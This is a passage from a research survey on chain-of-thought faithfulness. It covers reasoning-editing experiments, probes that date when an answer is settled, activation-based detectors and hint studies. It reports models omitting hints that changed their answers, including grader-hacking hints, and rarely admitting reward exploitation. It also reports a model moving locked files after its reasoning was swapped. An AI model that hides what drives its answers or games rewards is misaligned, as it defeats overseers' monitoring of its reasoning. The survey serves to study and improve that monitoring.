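These solutions came from a dataset, and a model may treat someone else's text differently from its own. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the models' own reasoning. They took 600 competition problems that nine open reasoning models could all solve and interrupted the reasoning at five points. The edits included inserting a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters. In most cases, the models recovered and reached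 the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. Recovery is easier on problems the models could already solve, because they can often start again.

Recovery from an edit often began with a written expression of doubt, such as "Wait". These expressions became more common right after an edit and returned to their usual frequency within about five sentences. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a switch to an unrelated topic early in the reasoning raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points, so a single written word can affect the outcome.

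Paraphrasing the text while keeping its meaning was the most consistently harmful edit. It removed much of the doubt from the text, and the models continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from the usual 15% to about 8%. Lanham and colleagues had found paraphrasing harmless, but their model wrote only about four sentences per problem, so there were probably few self-checks to remove.

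von Recum and colleagues also measured what recovery cost. The Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning at least 50% longer in every model. Many of those runs still ended in the right answer, so a test that compared only the answers would have missed the effect.

### When the model ignores an error

If a planted error doesn't change the answer, the model may still have used the text, because it may have read the error and corrected it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes recoveries in which the model explicitly identifies the error from those in which it doesn't mention it, and points out that a recovery the model explains is no evidence of unfaithfulness.

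Silent recoveries, in which a model reaches the right answer without correcting an error in its written reasoning, are harder to interpret. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. On school maths problems, the models recovered silently in 55–78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. On harder problems, they recovered silently in 41–59% of cases. The paper considers whether the models had memorised the answers or bypassed the text, but attributes the silent recoveries to hidden self-correction.

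The small network that Zhang and colleagues trained on false notes shows how this could work. It read a false arrangement but had the true one in its activations and calculated from that. Its text was unfaithful at that step because the network didn't use the value written there, but it may still have used the rest of the text.

An experimenter can test whether a model corrects errors in its written reasoning or ignores the reasoning altogether by replacing all of it with coherent reasoning for a slightly different problem, as Mouseli and Moayedi did. The replacement has no obvious error to correct. If the answer follows it, the model uses written reasoning at least some of the time, even if it ignores isolated errors.

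Silent correction may also be rare outside these experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model corrected its own mistake without comment. The only ones it found probably involved questions from the training data. A model may notice an error inserted by an experimenter more easily than one of its own, since its own errors come from the same computation that would have to catch them.

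### The influence of a single step

Editing one step at a time shows which parts of a text matter. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted a step, removed everything after it and measured the change in the model's confidence. If $m$ is the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong one, adjusted so that models are comparable, the measure is

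$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

If the gap shrinks from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it grows from 4 to 6, the score is −50.

In three open models, corrupting a step had the most effect 70–85% of the way through the text, for example at step 5 of 6 on school maths problems. Corrupting later steps had little effect or a negative one. However, an early corruption also removes more of the solution than a late one, so the score reflects both the error and the missing steps.

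On a set of logic problems, Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time, but its average score was −52.5, meaning that it became more confident when the researchers damaged its written reasoning. They interpret this reasoning as a justification after the fact. The result shows that the model could do without the written reasoning, but the reasoning still influenced the model by making it less sure of the right answer.

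Testing whether a step is necessary can miss steps that serve as backups. Suppose a model tracks the ball through positions 1, 1 and 3, then checks the answer by combining the swaps and gets 3 again. Corrupting the check doesn't change the answer if the original working is intact, and corrupting the working may not change it if the check is intact. Zhao, Sun and colleagues therefore measure how much the model's confidence changes when they alter the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps corrupted too. They average the sizes of the two changes to get the step's True-Thinking Score.

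Even by this more generous measure, most steps had little influence. On AIME competition problems, the average score for a Qwen-2.5 model was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. About 12% of the model's self-checks scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those in a Nemotron model. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. Many may be, but changing the numbers slightly won't reveal the influence of a step that matters because of its plan, as the lock statements showed.

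The researchers could also make a model use a step it had been ignoring. They computed the average difference between the activations at influential steps and at decorative ones. When they added this difference at an ignored step containing an error, some correct answers became wrong. Subtracting it stopped some errors from leading the model to a wrong answer.

Reading the text doesn't reveal which steps affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) restarts the model many times from each step and measures how often it reaches its original answer. In one geometry solution, two self-checks read almost alike, but only the later one had a large effect, raising the probability of the original answer by 0.42. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that probes could distinguish important steps from removable ones even before the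 model wrote what came next, while the text alone was not a reliable guide. A step's position is a partial clue. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that steps written after the answer has settled leave its probability unchanged.

### Patching the reasoning tokens

Edits to the text don't show how its influence travels through the network. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran models with and without a chain-of-thought. In one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the run without reasoning, and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. If the two falls are $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$, their index is

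$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

with safeguards for very small values. It is 1 if only the reasoning tokens matter, and 0 if they matter no more than the others.

On questions from StrategyQA, which need several facts to answer, the index was close to zero in most layers for most models. Its average over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and exactly zero for Qwen3-4B. On school maths problems, the index tended to be higher when the problem required more calculation.

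A score near zero doesn't prove that the model bypassed its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note that attention may already have copied the useful information to other tokens in an earlier layer. The control tokens can also include words from the question. If damaging those words affects the answer as much as damaging the reasoning does, the score is zero even though the answer depends on both. The evidence is also limited, because the main comparisons use only 20 questions. Two of the eleven models have identical entries in every column of the results, which suggests a copying error.

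Results for Qwen3-8B depend heavily on the task and the test. Its index is almost zero on StrategyQA, but replacing its reasoning in the file-lock task made it move locked files.

### What dependence leaves open

A model's answer can depend on written steps that leave out something important. If the cups prompt includes the brother's guess of cup 3, deleting the working "1, 1, 3" might change the answer, even if the guess, which the working doesn't mention, helped the model write the final 3.

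Zaman and Srivastava apply this kind of test to answers influenced by a hint that the reasoning never mentions. They replace the whole reasoning text with three dots and count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. The test is useful because reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. A changed answer shows that the model relied on something in the text, but not that the written steps match its computation. The text is also still incomplete, since it leaves out the hint.

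The file-lock swaps have the same limit. They show that the reasoning largely determines what the model does next, but Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that the swaps don't show how the model reached the conclusions it wrote down.

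## When the answer is settled relative to the text

Swapping or editing the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, but not when the network arrived at the answer. If the activations contain the final answer before the model writes anything, the written steps did not produce it, although they may still serve as a check. If each result can be read from the activations only when the text reaches it, the writing is probably part of the computation.

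### Three ways to date an answer

An experimenter stops the model partway through its reasoning and then does one of these:

- reads the answer from the activations with a probe, trained on many partial texts to predict what the model finally answers;
- cuts the reasoning short, adds a prompt that demands an answer at once, and sees which answer gets the highest probability (forced answering);
- gives the partial text to a second model, called a monitor, and asks which answer the text has committed to, if any.

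The first two methods use what the network has computed, while the third uses only what a reader can see. Two models, A and B, could both write "1, 1, 3" for the cups even if A combined the swaps while reading the prompt and B worked out each position as it wrote.

| Text so far | Probe or forced answer, model A | Probe or forced answer, model B | Monitor, either model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
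| Nothing | 3 | A guess | No answer yet |
| "1" | 3 | A guess | No answer yet |
| "1, 1" | 3 | 3 | No answer yet |
| "1, 1, 3" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Model A's text is performative reasoning, which means it reads like working towards an answer the network already had. The term doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

All three methods can mislead. A probe may predict the answer from something that merely correlates with it, such as a general bias towards "yes". Forcing an answer always produces one, even if the network can only guess, and the added prompt gives the network a few more forward passes to work with. A monitor may solve the question itself instead of reporting what is in the text.

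### Sums that appear as the model writes them

The best evidence for a model like B comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), whose paper *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* appeared at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They tested nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on small chains of equations. In a typical problem, the prompt is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and the model writes "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". The prompt also included three solved examples in this format, and nearly all the models solved nearly every problem.

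There were five levels of difficulty, and all problems at a level had the same layout. The researchers could therefore train a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe could not pass by memorising that 2 + 3 is 5. They dated the value of a variable $v$ to the first position at which the probe for some layer was more than 90% accurate,

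$$t^*(v) = \min\{t : \max_\ell \mathrm{acc}(t, \ell, v) > 0.9\},$$

counting positions from the start of the written reasoning, so that a negative $t^*$ would mean the value was there beforehand.

For Qwen2.5-7B, no value that required calculation had a negative $t^*$. Before the model started writing, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best for A 17.9%. Accuracy for B passed 90% within the equation "B = 5", and for A within "A = 6". In problems with three steps, the values became readable in the order the text stated them. The other models behaved similarly. In five of the nine models, the best early accuracy for A was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that the probes were predicting the most common digit. When the prompt included an equation that the answer didn't need, the probes never reached 90% accuracy for that equation's result.

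The researchers then patched in activations from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the text up to the target token fixed. Patching the equations in the question hardly affected the final answer, but patching the equations the model had written most recently often changed it to the other problem's answer. The "5" in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the activations at "B = 5" but not on those at "B = 2 + 3", so the model seems to have copied the result it had written instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

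Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful because the model has no answer in advance, computes each result as it writes it, and uses that result for the next one. The case is strong for these problems, but the format of the examples affects how much the model computes early. When the examples showed only the final "A = 6", Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the problems, and the best accuracy for A before the model began its output rose from 17.9% to 40.8%. So the model can compute more while reading, and apparently computes less then when it can write out the steps.

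When Llama-3.2-3B made mistakes, its text also differed from its activations in many cases. The probes had decoded the correct value at a token before the model wrote the wrong one. In one example, B was 4, and the probes decoded 4 before the model wrote 0.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Model A has real counterparts too. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from a description of how three things are ordered. They read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. Their probe was the average activation before a "yes" minus the average before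 a "no",

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}},$$

and they scored each new question by how closely its activation pointed in that direction. They shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

The results for the largest Gemma model depend heavily on the task. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or a subtly wrong version. They tested 50 answers per task.

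| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | AUROC of the probe | Changed by an ellipsis | Changed by wrong reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 87%, 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 90%, 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 78%, 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Ordering | 65%, 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and was weakest where reasoning helped most. In the other four models, it scored only 0.69 to 0.78 on the ordering questions. This largely resolves the apparent conflict with the arithmetic results. In both studies, answers come late on problems that need several steps, and Cox's other tasks mostly need recall or a quick judgement.

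### Does changing the early signal change the answer?

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added $\alpha w$ to the activations at every token the model wrote, with a positive $\alpha$ to push towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This often reversed answers that had been correct. As a control, they added equally large random vectors at right angles to $w$. Large random vectors also change answers, because a model that can no longer follow the question guesses and is wrong half the time. But the probe's direction was more effective than the control at reversing answers for every model and task, especially in the two largest models.

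The reasoning changed along with the answers. One model, pushed towards "yes" when asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, wrote that he is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In another case the model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable false premise takes intact reasoning, so the steering must be doing something more specific than damaging the model. That argument fits only a minority of the cases. In a random sample of 200 steered texts, GPT-5-mini classified 108 as having a false premise and a conclusion that still didn't follow, and only 47 as having a false premise that supported the answer. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have made the word "yes" more likely directly, rather than through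 any earlier commitment. Stopping the steering just before the answer would distinguish these possibilities, but Cox and colleagues leave that for later work.

So steering changes the answer in small models without special training in reasoning, but this doesn't establish that an early decision produced the original answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, steering had a negligible effect compared with the control, including on the anachronism questions, where the probe could still predict the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. They suspect that reasoning models rely more on what they write. That is plausible, but testing one model with one way of steering isn't enough to establish it.

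### Why one token is not enough

Long reasoning texts are harder to probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all three dating methods on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Ordinary linear probes trained to predict the final answer from a single token anywhere in the reasoning did little better than chance.

Linear probes worked in the other two studies because they always read a token that played the same role in every example, such as the colon before the reasoning or the equals sign in a fixed equation. In free-form reasoning, the 500th token might be a comma in one text and half of a chemical name in another. The activations there mostly help predict the next few words, and the answer may be readable only at a few scattered tokens.

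An attention probe reads all the tokens so far and learns which ones to favour. In its simplest form, with $h_t$ for the activation at token $t$, it calculates

$$a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}, \qquad \text{scores} = W\sum_t a_t h_t.$$

Training sets the vector $q$, which picks out informative tokens, and the matrix $W$, which turns their weighted average into a score for each answer. If only one token in 500 carries the answer, a large $q \cdot h_t$ at that token lets it outweigh the other 499. Boppana and colleagues trained these probes on randomly shortened texts so that they would work at any point in the reasoning.

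A probe given more text has more opportunity to compute the answer itself. That seems a minor worry here, because forced answers, which come directly from the model, gave much the same results.

### Recall questions and harder ones

The questions came from two multiple-choice tests with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests factual knowledge, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could reply that the text didn't yet indicate an answer, which gave it less reason to solve the question on its own.

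On MMLU, probes and forced answers matched the model's final choice with high accuracy from the start, long before the monitor could identify it. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference by comparing how steeply the probe's and monitor's accuracy rises. Suppose a probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 80% to 100% over the reasoning while a monitor's climbs from 10% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.9, so the gap is 0.7. A gap near zero means that each stretch of text improves the monitor's accuracy about as much as the probe's.

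| Model and test | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The measure would also be zero if a probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, so a low figure alone doesn't prove that the text reveals everything. This isn't a serious concern for R1 on GPQA, because the curves started close together. The contrast between GPQA and MMLU is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA is still more than half its gap on MMLU. So "hard questions produce genuine reasoning" is a fair summary of R1 but not quite of GPT-OSS.

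The MMLU tests also included four smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and the results varied with size. A probe of the smallest, the 1.5-billion-parameter model, began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Probes of the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had about the same accuracy, which stayed flat until late in the text. Only the full R1 had an answer that was readable early and then hardly changed. The gap between probe and monitor in the first half was also narrower for the smaller models, so their texts matched their activations more closely. These models differ from R1 in more than size, because they started as Qwen2.5 models and were trained differently.

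### Is backtracking for show?

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, or that they have just noticed something. A reader would learn little from these phrases if they were just as common when the answer was already settled. Boppana and colleagues selected the 215 of 522 R1 answers on MMLU for which the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. They used the monitor to mark three kinds of turning point.

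| Turning points per step | Confident throughout | All other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

In the paper's table, turning points were a little over twice as common in the less confident answers, and they still occurred about once every 50 steps in the most settled ones. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that turning points occur almost exclusively where the probe shows large shifts.

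Turning points in the text, such as "wait", also don't reliably mark when the answer changes. In R1's answers on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as elsewhere, but this didn't hold on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the shifts. Different choices of window and threshold changed these patterns substantially. A reader who sees "wait" several times can reasonably infer that the model hadn't settled on an answer from the start, but can't tell when it settled on one.

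### Stopping early

If the answer is settled, a program could stop the model and save the rest of the tokens. The attention probes suit this because their confidence closely matches how often they are right. For R1, stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% saved half of them on GPQA. In both cases the probe's answers kept 97% of the original accuracy. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.)

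If a model would have answered 90 questions in 100 correctly, keeping 97% of that accuracy means it now gets about 87. That is a good trade for many uses, but it also shows that the skipped text was changing some answers from wrong to right.

### Difficulty, and why a settled answer can change

How difficult a question is depends on the model. A question about an obscure treaty is hard for most people but can be easy for a model that has memorised the fact, while a short chain of sums may require several successive steps. How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on how much of the problem it can solve without writing, so its accuracy when it answers without written reasoning roughly predicts how performative its reasoning will be.

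Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A stronger model's activations may therefore settle on an answer from the start for questions where R1's moved toward it in step with the text. Nobody seems to have repeated the R1 comparison on such a model.

A probe that reads an answer early is still only predicting what the model will say. One question asked what a certain `print` statement does in Python 3. R1's probe at first predicted the answer that is right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched. By contrast, on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90%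 confident before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence hardly changed.

An observer could not have told with certainty from the first few steps which kind of text each would turn out to be. A check that confirms the answer leaves it unchanged, just as pointless text does, so to find out whether a check can affect the answer, an experimenter has to make the check fail.

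The test with wrong reasoning in Cox's study does roughly that. The anachronism questions had the most readable early answers, and all five models nearly always kept those answers when the reasoning was missing. Yet wrong reasoning changed 52 to 78% of them. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly", meaning that later text can overturn them. *Reasoning Theater* has no such test. It therefore shows that much of R1's text on MMLU is unnecessary for predicting the answer, but not that R1 would ignore text supporting a different answer.

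### Detectors that compare activations with text

Dating an answer requires knowing what the possible answers are. Several groups have tried to build something more general, a detector that takes any piece of reasoning and estimates whether it is faithful. A recent example is VERITAS, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It uses the J-lens, the method that reads activations as words they make the model likelier to say, and works as follows:

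1. Run a model over a question and a finished piece of reasoning, and save the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. Divide the reasoning into five equal phases.
2. Take questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful piece of reasoning. For each layer and phase, subtract the average unfaithful activation from the average faithful one.
3. Find the five words whose J-lens vectors best match each of these differences. The resulting "anchors" include *text*, *provided*, *statement* and *assess*.
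4. Measure how closely the activations for a new piece of reasoning match the anchors, and pass the results to a simple linear classifier.

The classifier gets three sets of features. "Map" records how strong the match is in each layer and phase, and "Profile" records which anchors match. "Dynamics" records whether the matches keep changing in the same direction. If $r_p$ lists the matches in phase $p$ at some layer, one of its features is

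$$\cos(r_p - r_{p-1},\ r_{p-1} - r_{p-2}),$$

which is close to 1 if the latest change continues the previous one and close to −1 if it reverses it. The same calculation runs from layer to layer.

Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful reasoning and its accuracy on unfaithful reasoning. In one benchmark, BonaFide, 87.5% of the examples are unfaithful, so a detector that labeled every example "unfaithful" would have an accuracy of 87.5% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

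| Benchmark | Content | VERITAS with Qwen3-4B | VERITAS with Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BonaFide | Questions with a misleading hint | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| FaithCoT-Bench: AQuA | Algebra | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| FaithCoT-Bench: LogiQA | Logic | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| FaithCoT-Bench: TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| FaithCoT-Bench: HLE-Bio | Hard questions in biomedicine | 0.641 | 0.621 |
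| Average | | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. Language models that judged the text alone did worse, averaging 0.575 and 0.502. These were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a current frontier model might do much better.

### Where the labels come from

These scores measure agreement with labels, and nobody examined a model's computation to make those labels. For FaithCoT-Bench, experts read each piece of reasoning and judged whether it was faithful. They agreed closely with each other, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can only judge how an explanation looks from outside. For BonaFide, all the reasoning ends in the answer that a misleading hint suggested, and the label depends on whether the text mentions relying on the hint. These labels are good evidence of whether the reasoning is complete, but little evidence of whether the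 stated steps match the computation.

A bigger problem is that VERITAS generally doesn't use activations from the model that wrote the reasoning. Ten models produced the texts in BonaFide, and FaithCoT-Bench includes texts by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose activations are not public. Wang and colleagues feed the finished texts to Qwen3 or Llama and record that model's activations. Anything GPT-4o-mini computed but didn't write will be missing from Llama's activations unless Llama happens to compute the same thing.

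VERITAS therefore seems to be a sophisticated text classifier that uses another model's activations as features. A classifier trained on Llama's activations kept 81 to 89% of its balanced accuracy when applied unchanged to Qwen's, which is unsurprising if the signal lies in the wording that both models read. It could still be useful for flagging suspicious reasoning. To show that it detects a mismatch between the written reasoning and the computation, researchers would have to run it on the model that wrote the text, in cases where they know by other means how that model got its answer.

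*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* comes closer to this by intervening in reasoning models themselves. It finds that directions in the middle and later layers partly encode whether reasoning is faithful. Steering the models along these directions made their reasoning monitorable again in up to 46% of cases, with side effects below 5%.

### Turning activations into sentences

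Probes and anchors can only find what a researcher has labelled in advance. A natural language autoencoder instead describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

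$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check a description directly against what an activation encodes, so the quality of the reconstruction stands in for accuracy.

The verbaliser initially produced nonsense, so the researchers began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After full training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

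In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and turned both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

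The method also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the non-English language well before the model used it. This led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

However, the descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They recommend the method mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which they then test in other ways.

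These descriptions get wrong the kind of detail needed to tell when the model reached its answer. Good reconstruction is only a partial safeguard. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance but carries many of the intermediate results, so an autoencoder that captures 70% of the variance could still miss it. The verbaliser, like a powerful probe, might also work out an answer that the original model had not yet reached.

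In December 2026, Lindsey reported that tools that translate activations into text had proved practical enough for Anthropic to base some of its working monitors on them, but that its interpretability team did not at that point consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

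## What the written reasoning leaves out or gets wrong

Researchers often test written reasoning without examining the model's internals. They add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the chain-of-thought mentions it.

### The hint experiment

The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers (C).
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A).
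3. Keep the question only if the model's answer moves to (A).
4. Count how often the chain-of-thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

This works without looking inside the model, because the experimenter put one cause of the new answer there. But some answers would have changed anyway, since models often vary when asked twice. Suppose that 30 answers out of 100 move to the hinted option and 10 move to one of the two remaining options. If random changes spread evenly, about 5 of the 30 had nothing to do with the hint. With four options, the share of switches caused by the hint is roughly

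$$1 - \frac{q}{2p},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that move to the hinted option and $q$ the share that move elsewhere. Here it is 5/6, or 25 switches. If the text acknowledges the hint in 10 cases, the corrected rate is 10/25 = 40%, not 33%. The correction works badly when the hint is right, because a model that tries again is more likely to land on the correct option than on a random one.

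According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They used cues such as an expert's suggestion, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention the cues.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint and questions from MMLU and GPQA.

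| Hint | What the prompt contains |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | A person suggests an answer |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, written by the experimenters, in which the model gives that answer |
| Visual pattern | A black square next to the correct option in every solved example, and next to the hinted option in the question |
| Metadata | Tags around the question that list its answer |
| Grader hacking | Code that checks the answer and shows which one it accepts |
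| Unethical information | A message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer |

According to Young's summary, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Written reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

The Anthropic researchers also tried to raise these rates with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The rates rose modestly and then levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

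These rates cover only questions where a hint changed the answer, and they measure only whether the text mentions that hint, so they don't mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning is unfaithful.

### Twelve more models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across models, the rate was lowest for consistency hints, at 35.5%, followed by sycophancy hints, at 53.9%.

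The number of admissions found depends on the judge. In related work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. R1's 39% may also depend partly on the judge. In a later repeat of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 found far more admissions in R1's texts than Claude 3 Opus did, and only the older judge's count was close to the original figure.

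Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their replies. A simpler explanation is that a reply is a summary and leaves most things out. A keyword can also appear in a sentence that dismisses the hint. Either way, people who see only the reply learn much less about the hint.

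How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single acknowledgment rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used.

### Hints that take work to use

The hints in the table practically state the answer, so a model can use all of them without any written reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) tested clues that are harder to decipher. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems they had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, so the models could hardly guess them. One clue was a programmer's note that gave the answer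 as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have deciphered the clue without writing out their reasoning. Under METR's "relaxed faithfulness" standard, the text must either mention the clue or show the steps used to decipher it. Only three runs plausibly failed this standard. Under a strict standard, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

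The relaxed standard accepts some written reasoning that contains false statements, not just omissions. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text passes because the arithmetic matches what the model had to do, even though the numbers came from the clue and not a dream.

METR also gave the texts to another model, o3, which judged from the reasoning whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that hadn't used one. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the solver could use them without writing anything. This may be easier than detecting hidden influences in general, because the solvers couldn't do these problems on their own, and a correct answer without a proper derivation stands out. METR had to use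 an unnatural prompt to get enough data, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, ran a similar comparison on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Dhoot used questions each model could usually answer correctly and added hints that pointed to wrong answers. A simple hint stated the option, while a complex one might give it as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. That works out to (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C.

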